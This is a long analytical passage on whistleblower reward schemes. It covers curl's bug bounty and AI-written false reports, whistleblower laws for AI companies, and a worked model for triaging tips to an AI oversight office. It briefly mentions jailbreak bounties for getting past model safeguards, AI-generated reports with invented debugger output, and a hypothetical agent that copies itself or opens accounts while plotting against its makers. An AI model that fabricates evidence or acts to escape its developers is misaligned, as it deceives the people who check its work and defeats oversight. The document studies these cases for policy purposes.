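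The evidence on harm to innocent firms is indirect. Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman, whose work Buccirossi and colleagues summarise, studied share prices around news of the law that created the SEC's present reward scheme. On average, the new rules raised companies' values. The gains were larger at firms that had lobbied against the scheme, especially those with poor internal controls. Investors evidently didn't expect baseless accusations to cost more than the scheme would save by exposing or preventing fraud. But the share prices reflected investors' expectations, not the scheme's results, and an average gain could hide losses at particular firms.

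The data are also old. The study of health care frauds ends in 2004, the study of enforcement actions uses allegations up to 2010, and the list of qui tam suits stops in 2012. They predate the recent surge in suits by data miners and nearly all of the SEC's experience with its present scheme. The finding that professional relators did not dominate the courts may therefore no longer hold.

An agency with a new reward scheme could fill much of the gap by first advertising it only in randomly chosen regions. Reviewers who did not know where a tip came from could then investigate a sample from the regions with advertising and a sample from those without, including tips that the agency had closed. Comparing the two groups would show how many extra tips the reward attracted, how many of them were true, and whether staff had become more likely to close sound ones.

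## The curl bug bounty and machine-written reports

Those experiments and court records all predate AI models that can write a plausible report in minutes. Software projects were among the first affected, because many have run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's bounty in early 2026 because false reports, many of them written by AI, were wearing out his team. Within months, curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, without paying for any of them, and most described a real defect.

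### When the bounty worked

The bounty began in 2019. Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* reports that it had brought in 415 reports by January 2024. Of these, 64 described genuine security flaws and 77 ordinary bugs or something similar. The other two-thirds were worthless. They typically came from "luck seekers" who had searched the code for suspicious patterns, and the team could dismiss them almost as fast as spam.

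AI made bad reports slower to dismiss. On 28 December 2023 a user with a decent record reported a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. The report was detailed, in good English, and came with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw. He asked the sender several questions, received invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon. According to LWN, a Linux news site, another report included fake output from a debugger (a tool for watching a program run) for a function that did not exist in curl.

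By early July 2025, only about 5 percent of that year's reports had proved genuine, down from 15 percent in the bounty's first years. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, classed about 20 percent as "AI slop" but suspected that AI had also written some of the others. He later put the share at 30 to 70 percent and said it was hard to measure.

Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in all. At a 5 percent success rate, the team had to read 20 reports to find one genuine flaw, which took 30 to 240 hours. At the old rate, it would have taken 10 to 78 hours. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all their curl time for the week.

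The senders had much less to lose. The bounty had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 flaws, or about $1,100 each, so a report with a 5 percent chance of success was worth about $55 on average to a sender who had spent a few minutes with a chatbot.

### Bans, declarations and a filing fee

In May 2025 Stenberg began requiring people who submitted reports to declare whether they had used AI, and said the team would instantly ban anyone who sent slop, according to a post quoted by Willison (2025). But a banned person could open a new account on HackerOne, the platform that handled curl's reports. HackerOne also lowers a sender's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but this penalty matters mainly to professionals and hardly at all to someone with a week-old account.

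Stenberg also considered a filing fee that the project would refund for sound reports. Suppose the fee was $100. Someone with a 5 percent chance of success would, on average, gain $55 from the reward and lose $95 in fees, so they would stay away. A skilled researcher with an 80 percent chance would gain $880 and lose only $20. But as with tips to agencies, some people overestimate their chances. Many senders seemed to believe they were helping, and someone who wrongly puts their chance at 80 percent would pay the fee too. Stenberg rejected the idea for other reasons. He thought a fee would be hostile in a project meant to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

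### What happened when the money stopped

Curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flood "dried out substantially", though he acknowledged that some senders might not have found the new address. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

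| Period | Reward | Reports received | Genuine security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to the end of 2023 | Yes | 415 in total | 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | Yes | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Far fewer than before | Unknown |
| March to May 2026 | No | Twice the 2025 rate, or more than 1 a day | 15–16% |

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the slop had almost disappeared by April, even though nearly every sender was now using AI. A larger share of reports also pointed to ordinary bugs, averaging about 43 percent in 2026, compared with 19 percent in the bounty's first years.

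AI tools were improving around the time curl stopped paying for reports, and better tools can explain why the reports then improved and doubled in number. Ending the bounty may well have driven away some of the people who were guessing for money, but it can't explain the doubling. More than two dozen other projects told Stenberg, in what he called an unscientific poll, that they had seen the same change. They included the browser Firefox, which still pays for reports.

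### Too many accurate reports

Accurate reports create more work for the team than false ones, which it only has to refute. For an accurate report, someone has to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared, and explain it to the public. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that he was spending almost all his days on such reports, and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. With about half the release cycle left, the team had confirmed twelve security flaws for curl's next release, a project record. Stenberg expected to publish at least 60 over the year, compared with the 81 the bounty had produced in about six years.

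In July the team refused all security reports for a month. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No paying customer seemed worried, and the maintainers caught up on work they had neglected. It is harder to know whether attackers gained from the break. On 15 September, six weeks after the team reopened, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic reported curl's worst flaw in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the researcher had found the flaw in early July, the report would have waited about a month.

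Stenberg writes in *curl 8.23.0* that that release fixed 24 security flaws and that the team handling them had six members. Since 26 October, curl has told people to report less serious flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and to report only serious ones privately. The team can quickly place more than 90 percent of reports in the less serious group. Public reporting gives attackers a little longer to exploit those flaws. The team considered ignoring the most minor ones, but if curl refuses to list a genuine flaw in the public register of vulnerabilities, someone else can have it listed.

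Anthropic's scanning service then reported 45 suspected security flaws to curl in a single email on 5 November, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). Curl had signed up for the service.

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong finding proposed a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Only 11 percent of the findings were security flaws, a lower share than in the bounty's early years, but 91 percent identified a real defect. The team had recently become stricter about what it counts as a security flaw. No user had ever run into most of the bugs, and Stenberg said curl might leave the service if the findings stayed this trivial. Like New York's idling complaints, the findings were mostly accurate, but each did little to reduce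 harm.

### How other bounties responded

Bugcrowd runs bounties for other organisations, and its queue of unread reports grew by 334 percent in three weeks in early 2026. Nearly all the growth came from poor reports, according to Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*. In March, Bugcrowd limited how many reports a person with a weak record can have open at once. With a limit of three, for example, that person could not file a fourth until staff had dealt with one of the others. This protects the queue without banning anyone, and the person can still get a true report read by choosing their best three. It does less to stop people who open new accounts, the same weakness curl had found in bans.

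At HackerOne, by contrast, submissions rose by 76 percent in the year to March 2026 while the share describing real flaws held at 25 percent, according to *AI bug bounty in 2026*, an article on the programmers' site DEV. For every 100 reports a year earlier, HackerOne now received 176, and the number of real ones rose from 25 to 44. These figures contradict the article's conclusion that the increase was "almost entirely noise". The number of false reports also rose, from 75 to 132, so the staff had far more to read even though the average report was no worse. HackerOne has introduced AI agents to help its customers check reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

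Other programmes ask for better evidence. GitHub's *Raising the bar* tells newcomers to its bounty to put effort into a working demonstration of the flaw and to read a list of findings that don't qualify. Firefox now gives more weight to confirmed flaws and less to theoretical ones, according to Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026*. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, instead requires senders to have a minimum HackerOne score, based on their past reports.

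A working demonstration used to take a researcher a good deal of effort, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two", so the effort of producing one no longer deters people. Requiring a demonstration still helps, because the team can run it to see whether it works instead of reading the code three times, but it doesn't solve the problem of receiving a large number of true reports.

For the same reason, the Internet Bug Bounty, a donor-funded pool that had paid curl's rewards, closed to new reports on 27 March 2026. It had spent 80 percent of its reward money on finding flaws and 20 percent on fixing them. HackerOne, which hosts the pool, said AI was speeding up discovery and had changed the balance between finding and fixing. Node.js lost its funding as a result and paused its own bounty, according to the project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. When AI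 finds flaws this quickly, a donor may do more good by paying people to fix them. Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to do this.

### Testing code and testing conduct

AI companies' own safety bounties also depend on proof that a reviewer can rerun. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards, that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions in a set. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got its model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers from a fresh conversation. A reviewer can enter the prompt and count the answers. But these bounties are for findings about how a model behaves, so they would not cover a report that managers had hidden the results of a safety test.

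To check a report like that, an investigator would need the test records, the managers' emails and probably a witness, and might spend months getting them. Nobody could check it by running a program. Faked evidence is also harder to expose. Curl's team could search the code for the function shown in a debugger session and discover that the session was invented. To show that a leaked memo was forged, an agency might have to ask the company for the original, which would reveal the investigation. An agency also could not share the work as curl does, by publishing accusations and inviting strangers to assess them, without exposing informants and harming innocent firms.

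The largest difference is that AI can examine curl's source code, which is public, but not a company's private emails. Curl's reports became accurate because better models could find real flaws in the code. A better model can also help an outsider write a more convincing accusation against a company, but the accusation is no more likely to be true unless the evidence is in public records of the kind that data miners search. An agency could therefore have the trouble that curl had in 2025 without the improvement that followed.

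Matching reports may also become weaker evidence. Curl now receives detailed duplicate reports because different people get the same findings from similar tools. If ten people ask the same chatbot what a company is probably hiding, an agency may receive ten similar tips that all come from one guess.

But rejecting tips because they sound machine-written would be a mistake. Stenberg noted in 2024 that some people use AI only to translate or tidy up their reports. An engineer with real evidence but imperfect English might do the same, as might an insider who fears a manager would recognise their writing style.

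## Channels and proposals for whistleblowers at AI companies

As of December 2026, an engineer with evidence that an AI company is hiding a danger can report it to several authorities, but no channel set up for AI pays a reward. The SEC could pay one if the evidence showed that the company had misled its investors, and Congress is considering a reward for reports of smuggled AI chips. The other AI laws and bills only protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

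| Law or channel | Who is covered | Where they can report | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to an AI provider | The AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act, and other dangers to fundamental rights, health or public trust | Open since November 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, or inside the company | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
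| New York's labour law | Employees and individual contractors | Public bodies or a supervisor | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal authorities, Congress, or inside the company | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and poor responses to substantial and specific dangers | Bill, in a Senate committee in June 2026 |

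All four require a reasonable belief, in slightly different words, so they still protect a person who turns out to be wrong. But this test only determines whom a company may not punish. Someone who fails it can still send a report, and an agency has to read it.

### The EU's three channels

The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* takes anonymous reports and supporting documents from people "professionally connected" to a provider. Whistleblowers can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who qualify. People outside the EU can use the tool, but they don't get the EU's protection against retaliation, which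 has covered reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

Members of the public have a separate form, described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. They must give their names, and they can't use it to complain that a company has broken the rules for general-purpose models. Firms that build products on another company's model can complain about breaches of those rules through a third channel. Their complaints must be signed and reasoned, and the accused company can get access to the file, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

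An outside researcher who suspects that a company skipped a required safety evaluation therefore has no obvious form to fill in. This should keep out many tips based on guesswork, but it could also keep out well-founded tips from outsiders like Markopolos. The restriction is hard to enforce because the AI Office can't easily check an anonymous sender's connection to a company.

The EU AI Office's whistleblowing tool offers no reward, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, which helps insiders at AI companies and advised on the tool's design, says three dedicated staff receive the reports. They have to tell each sender within 14 working days whether the office can handle the case, and normally give feedback within three months. The US tax service has found such duties expensive when it receives many weak claims.

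### California and New York

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an early version of SB 53 covered contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess or deal with the risk of serious incidents, so it does not cover an engineer on another team who comes across an alarming test result.

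That engineer still has some protection. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a breach of any law, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an engineer who reports that the company ignored its own framework is reporting a breach of the law. The gap in protection is for reports of dangers that the framework doesn't cover.

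Even safety staff have only limited protection when they report a danger rather than a breach. SB 53 covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that arise in certain ways, such as through biological weapons or a model that escapes control. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that can guide terrorists in making conventional explosives. The law might not protect an employee who reported such a model, however many people the explosives could kill.

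New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act doesn't appear to add protections or rewards for whistleblowers. It matters to them mainly because it creates new legal duties, and the state's labour law already protects employees who report breaches of such duties.

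Nobody appears to have published how many reports any of these channels has received. The first counts should come from California, where SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised annual figures from 2027. They will show how many reports insiders make through a channel that offers no reward, a useful baseline if California ever adds one.

### The federal proposals

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover far more people than SB 53. A worker who suffers retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could go before a jury if the department took more than 180 days to decide. A worker who won would get the job back and receive double back pay. Companies could not use a contract to make employees give up these rights.

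The bill was still in committee in June 2026, more than a year after Senator Grassley introduced it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say this is the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also say the amendment extends the protections to contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

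The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues say all three proposals use a reasonable-belief test and cover reports made inside or outside the company, but they think Grassley's is the strongest. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so it might replace some of California's and New York's rules instead of adding to them. Obernolte and Trahan published it in June to gather comments before introducing it formally. Many observers thought it unlikely to pass the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

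Grassley's bill would not protect people who take their concerns to the public. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The bill would protect someone in the same position who talked to a regulator or a member of Congress, but not someone who talked to a journalist.

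### Dangers that break no law

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can, with a little coaxing, effectively help someone make a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. The Institute for Law & AI uses this case to show the main gap in existing law. If the release is legal, California's general whistleblower law doesn't protect an employee who warns the government. The employee may also have to reveal trade secrets, and federal law grants immunity for that only when the employee is reporting a suspected violation of law.

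Advocates therefore want to protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, and New York and Illinois also use it for private-sector employees. Sayidali and colleagues, who mention only New York's law, argue that the standard is familiar to courts and doesn't require employees to wait until a danger is catastrophic.

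One concern is that legal protection for reporting risks would also cover ordinary disagreements. Staff at AI companies often argue about whether a model is safe enough to release. If everyone who lost such an argument could take it to a regulator under legal protection, the regulator might spend its time settling the companies' internal debates.

Part of the answer is that vague fears fail the test. A federal appeals court explained the test in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, after a chief of the US Park Police lost her job for telling a newspaper that understaffing had made a busy parkway more dangerous. The court considers how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. A danger that could arise only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't count. The chief, who had described a particular road and its patrols, eventually won her job back.

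An AI researcher would probably pass this test by reporting that a named model gave testers working instructions for a pathogen and that the company will release the model on Friday, but a report that advanced AI might one day escape human control would probably fail. The emphasis on timing is awkward for AI, because some of the gravest risks researchers describe are years away.

The test is less helpful when both sides accept the evidence. Suppose a model's safeguards block 97 percent of dangerous requests. One researcher thinks that is enough, and another thinks the remaining 3 percent could get people killed. Grassley's bill covers a failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger, so the second researcher might qualify even if the company had recognised the danger and acted on it. Some reports of ordinary disagreements would therefore qualify.

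The bill probably would not swamp an agency with reports. It covers only people who have worked for the company, which limits their number, and many of them will have seen the test results they are arguing about. It also offers them no money. A more realistic drawback is that companies would find it harder to dismiss an underperforming employee who had recently raised a safety concern. This is roughly what the Hamburg experiment would lead us to expect when filing a report is enough to gain protection.

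The Institute for Law & AI also proposes a government hotline or office to receive these reports. If companies worry about their trade secrets, the law could protect only employees who report to that office, which would need experience handling sensitive information. The institute suggests placing it in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

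### A reward for reports of smuggled chips

The same bureau would run the only proposed reward scheme specific to AI, under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have found ways around the rules. The act would pay people whose information leads to a fine. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. In June it was pending in the House, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

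The bill would let the bureau pay 10 to 30 percent of the fine it collects, according to the text on congress.wiki (2026). Payment would be discretionary, as at Britain's tax authority. Foreigners and outsiders could qualify, and the information could come from a person's own analysis. There is a good argument for including outsiders. Lawfare describes how TechInsights, an independent research firm, examined a chip from the Chinese company Huawei and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC appeared to have made it. By the time TSMC told the US authorities, millions of chips had gone to China.

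The rewards could be large. Export law allows fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, and Rounds' office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. A $200 million fine would yield an award of $20 million to $60 million. But a smuggler who works through foreign shell companies may never pay the fine, and then the informant gets nothing. Informants will do better if they can implicate an American supplier with assets to seize.

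The intake rules are stricter than the SEC's in some ways. The bureau would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, would have to open a formal investigation. It would also have to update the sender at least every 90 days (Rounds' office says 30 days). Senders could file anonymously, but only information submitted under penalty of perjury could earn an award.

The bureau could also ban people from reporting after they had sent several reports it judged not credible. Unlike the SEC's three-strikes rule, this could stop someone who sends thousands of tips. But it is also much harsher on honest senders, since someone who twice mistook a legal shipment for a smuggled one could lose the right to report a third. A determined nuisance could still get round the ban by filing anonymously.

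The duty to investigate every credible report could cause more trouble than false reports. The Senate's text sets no minimum size, so any well-documented report would require a formal investigation, even one about a handful of chips. The version introduced in the House would pay only when the fine collected exceeds $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which would give people less reason to report small cases. The bureau would also have to fund the scheme from its existing budget until the first fines came in, so it would have no new money to handle an early rush of reports.

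### What 30 well-known cases can show

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers. They suggest paying 10 to 30 percent of the sanction, as the SEC does, or a larger share if sanctions are too low to make up for a lost career in AI. They randomly selected 30 cases, spanning 1978 to 2020, from public lists of notable whistleblowers and researched each for 1.5 to 3 hours.

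At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87 percent seemed to act partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge. Money played a part in 27 percent of cases, though only four people had used a procedure that could have led to a reward. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. The sample therefore supports protecting whistleblowers more clearly than it supports paying them. Beri and Baker rely mostly on other research for the effect of rewards.

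Most reports to an AI scheme could still come from outsiders, despite the high share of insiders in the sample, because the sample contains only successful, well-known cases. Suppose an agency receives 100 tips from insiders, of which 20 succeed, and 900 from outsiders, of which 2 succeed. A study of the successes would find that 91 percent came from insiders, although outsiders sent 90 percent of the tips. The share of insiders may also be lower among less famous successes. Beri and Baker cite an SEC figure of 62 percent.

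Markopolos was one of the two people in the sample who were definitely outsiders, and the only whistleblower whose sole motive may have been money. A scheme open only to insiders with pure motives would have excluded him on both counts.

Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often those reports succeed. That is right about deterrence, but it leaves out the time investigators spend on false reports and the sound ones they may miss as a result. Beri and Baker deliberately focus on attracting tips, and their only advice on processing them is that the office should have enough staff and money. Their study can't show how many false reports a reward would bring.

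They know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. There are no published figures from the existing AI channels either, so predictions about the quality of reports still have to rely on evidence from other industries.

### What a share of the fine would be worth

SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If California paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fine, as Beri and Baker suggest, the award for a maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000. A single maximum fine would not qualify for an award under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million.

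| Law | Largest fine | 10 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act, fixed maximum | €15 million | €1.5 million | €4.5 million |
| EU AI Act, company with €10 billion in turnover | €300 million | €30 million | €90 million |

The last row applies because the EU can fine a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The awards are hypothetical because none of the three laws provides for awards. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine.

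Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake. Someone who expects to lose that much and sees a 50 percent chance of being paid needs an award of more than $4 million to come out ahead on average. For an award of 30 percent of the fine to be that large, the fine would have to exceed $13.3 million. Some researchers would be giving up much more. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was talking about a competitor, and few people get such offers, but even 30 percent of the €300 million fine would only roughly equal one of those bonuses.

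Double back pay could easily be worth more than the reward. Under Grassley's bill, a researcher earning $500,000 a year who won a retaliation case after two years out of work would receive $2 million, nearly seven times the largest possible award from a $1 million fine. The researcher would have to prove retaliation, which is often difficult, but would not have to wait for the government to win a case against the company.

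As with the Justice Department's fraud tip line, an award of up to $300,000 might do little to persuade the senior people who know the most to report. It would mean much more to a contractor who tests models for an hourly wage, and some contractors see important things.

Paying a higher percentage wouldn't solve the problem. Beri and Baker point out that the reward has to be smaller than the fine, since otherwise an employee and a company could break the law together and split the profit. With a maximum fine of $1 million, no permissible percentage would cover a $2 million loss. A danger that breaks no law would produce no fine to share, so a scheme that rewarded warnings about such dangers would need another source of money and a way to decide which warnings deserved a reward.

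## An intake process for AI tips, worked through with numbers

Suppose a government opens an office that takes reports about AI developers and pays tipsters a share of any fine. Reports would come from three groups, whose sizes are invented here: 10,000 employees and contractors of the developers, 2,000 outside researchers who test their public models, and 100 million people who use their chatbots. If one user in 5,000 files a report each year, the office receives 20,000 reports from users, twice as many as it would if every employee and contractor filed one. Securities regulators are less exposed to this volume of public reports because few people deal with a company's accounts every day.

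One invented report from each group shows what the office would have to sort.

- A contractor who tests models says a new one gave usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen in 14 of 200 trials. The company's draft safety report gives the figure as zero. The contractor names the manager who told the team to delete the 14 results, and says the model comes out in nine days.
- A researcher put the same 400 questions about dangerous chemistry to a public model before and after an update. It refused 392 the first time and 364 the second. The researcher concludes that the company has dropped a safeguard promised in its published safety framework.
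- A user has talked to a chatbot most nights for two months. It has written that it is copying itself to other computers and plotting against its makers. The user is frightened and attaches 60 pages of conversation.

### From the form to a decision

The form should cover what happened, when, how the sender knows and what evidence exists. For AI tips, it should also cover which model was involved, whether someone else could repeat the result, and whether the system did something or only wrote about doing it. The SEC's online form takes about 30 minutes, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Refines Online System for Reporting Financial Tips* (2025). That won't deter someone with 60 pages to send, but the answers make the first reading faster.

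The first reader passes on the contractor's report because it names a person and documents, and the researcher's because anyone with access to the model can test it. In the user's report, the reader looks for evidence that the chatbot did something, since a chatbot can write that it is copying itself when it has no means of doing so, especially in reply to leading questions. If the report contains only the chatbot's statements, the reader closes it as unfounded. If the user had given the chatbot control of a computer, and a log shows it opening accounts elsewhere, the reader passes the report on.

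On the same day, staff check for urgent danger, meaning serious harm that could happen before an ordinary review would finish. The contractor's report qualifies because of the release date, so a specialist contacts the contractor that afternoon. The model in the researcher's report is already public, so the specialist reruns 20 of the questions to see whether it is giving out anything dangerous.

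Technical review takes longer. The fall in refusals that the researcher measured, from 98 to 91 percent, is too large to be chance, but it could have an innocent explanation. The company may have decided that some of the questions were textbook chemistry, or the researcher's account may have switched to a different version of the model. The Justice Department asks data miners to consider alternative explanations before they sue, and the office could ask the same of researchers. The reviewer then repeats the questions from several accounts and reads the new answers. If the answers contain nothing beyond a school textbook, the inference about the safeguard is much weaker.

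The reviewer can't rerun the contractor's test because the model isn't public. They can only check whether the account fits the company's known methods, and then the office has to request evidence. It should ask the company for the raw logs of all its dangerous-capability tests that quarter, since a request for one folder would point to the contractor as the source. The office would need the legal power to demand these logs. If the logs have gaps, investigators interview the manager and the rest of the team.

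The office gives a reason for closing each report. It tells the researcher that it repeated the test and what it found. It tells the user, in a short standard reply, that the conversation shows no action by the system and what evidence would reopen the matter.

### Staffing for 2,000 reports and for 20,000

All the inputs below are assumptions. An employee works 1,800 hours a year, and the first reader passes on 90 percent of serious reports and 9 percent of the rest.

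| | 2,000 reports | 20,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reports | 20 | 20 |
| First reading, at 20 minutes each | 667 hours | 6,667 hours |
| Serious reports that pass | 18 | 18 |
| Other reports that pass | 178 | 1,798 |
| Technical review, at 8 hours each | about 1,570 hours | about 14,530 hours |
| Employees needed for both steps | 1.2 | 11.8 |

The work grows almost tenfold while the number of serious reports stays the same. An office with five employees has 9,000 hours. If it received 20,000 reports, it could read them all and then review 292 of the 1,816 that pass, but it would have no time left for investigations. If it picked the 292 at random, it would reach about 3 of the 18 serious reports.

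Technical review takes more than twice as many hours in total as reading, so a more accurate first screen can save a lot of time. Each percentage point off the 9 percent saves about 1,600 hours, or nearly five minutes per report received. A reader who could cut the rate to 3 percent without losing serious reports could spend 49 minutes on each report instead of 20 before the office lost time overall. It may therefore be better for people who understand AI testing, rather than clerks, to read the reports first.

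The next table compares this with two other measures. The estimate for grouping assumes that half the reports duplicate others and that spotting a duplicate takes two minutes. The estimate for the limit assumes that a few people send 8,000 of the reports and that the office reads only 400 of those.

| Measure, with 20,000 reports | Reading and grouping | Technical review | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
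| None | 6,667 | 14,530 | 21,197 |
| First screen passes 3% of other reports | 6,667 | 4,939 | 11,606 |
| Grouping duplicates | 4,000 | 7,330 | 11,330 |
| Limit on repeat senders | 4,133 | 9,058 | 13,191 |
| All three | 2,480 | 1,627 | 4,107 |

With these inputs, no single measure is clearly best, and the ranking would change if there were fewer duplicates or no prolific senders. Together, the three measures cut the work by four-fifths, which would leave the five employees more than half their time for investigations. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that none of the measures loses a serious report. Someone who has sent 200 worthless reports may be right about the next one, so reports over the limit should wait in a queue rather than be deleted.

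A separate queue for insiders saves few hours, but it is the most useful measure for an office that can't keep up because it changes which reports the office reaches. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 reports come from employees and contractors, including 15 of the 20 serious ones. If the office's five staff members send all 200 to technical review, they spend 1,600 hours and reach all 15, compared with about 3 under random selection.

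This process works only if the office can tell who is an insider. If 2,000 users falsely tick the box saying they are insiders, the queue grows to 2,200 reports and 17,600 hours of work. Asking for a message from a work account would be dangerous because, as specialists told GAO, employers can monitor those accounts. The office could instead ask about the sender's team, its internal tools and how it records tests, and spend ten minutes judging the answers.

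### When a missed report could be catastrophic

Reviewing a report is worthwhile if

*pL* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the report is serious, *L* is the expected loss if the office misses a serious one, and *C* is the cost of the review. At an assumed $100 an hour, an eight-hour review costs $800.

With 2,000 reports, the first reader rejects 1,804, of which 2 are serious, or about 1 in 900. Reviewing all the rejected reports would be worth the money if missing a serious one costs more than about $720,000. With 20,000 reports, the reader rejects 18,184, still including 2 serious ones, so reviewing them all would be worth the money only if each serious report missed costs more than about $7.3 million.

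California's SB 53 counts $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. If handling a serious report properly has a 1 percent chance of preventing that much damage, *L* is $10 million, and the office should review everything in both cases. Reviewing 20,000 reports would take 160,000 hours a year, which requires about 89 employees and costs $16 million. A government might reasonably pay this, but a new office is unlikely to get that much funding. With a fixed staff, the main drawback of reviewing a doubtful report is that a better one has to wait.

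A second reading is a cheaper safeguard. In the smaller case, rereading the 1,804 rejected reports takes about 600 hours. If the second reader is as accurate as the first and judges independently, the second reading recovers 1.8 of the 2 serious reports among them and sends 162 others to technical review. The extra work takes about 1,900 hours in total and costs $106,000 for each serious report recovered. The SEC already has at least two attorneys evaluate each tip, according to the National Law Review.

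It is hard to keep a second reader's judgment independent of the first's, as the FBI found in 2018. On 5 January a caller to its tip line warned that Nikolas Cruz might attack a school. The operator searched the FBI's records, found a closed lead about Cruz, and consulted a supervisor. Bowdich (2018), a senior FBI official, told the Senate that they closed the matter without sending it to a field office. On 14 February Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Two people had considered the call, but the supervisor heard about it from the operator, and the earlier closure may have made it seem less urgent when it should have made it seem more urgent. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the FBI then doubled the number of supervisors reviewing tips taken by staff who are not agents. More reviewers help most if they read the original report before they learn what the first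 reader thought.

A low threshold for severe danger also encourages exaggeration, because senders will learn to mention mass death if any mention of it moves a report to the front. The user's report of a plotting chatbot makes the gravest allegation of the three. The urgent-danger check should therefore look for a way the harm could happen and a date by which it might, both of which the contractor supplied.

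The office should set a higher threshold for contacting the company than for reviewing a report internally. Suppose a request for evidence costs the office $5,000 and the company $50,000 in legal fees. If *L* is $10 million, the request is worthwhile when the report has at least about a 0.5 percent chance of being serious. An internal review needs only a 0.008 percent chance.

### Who may file, and on what terms

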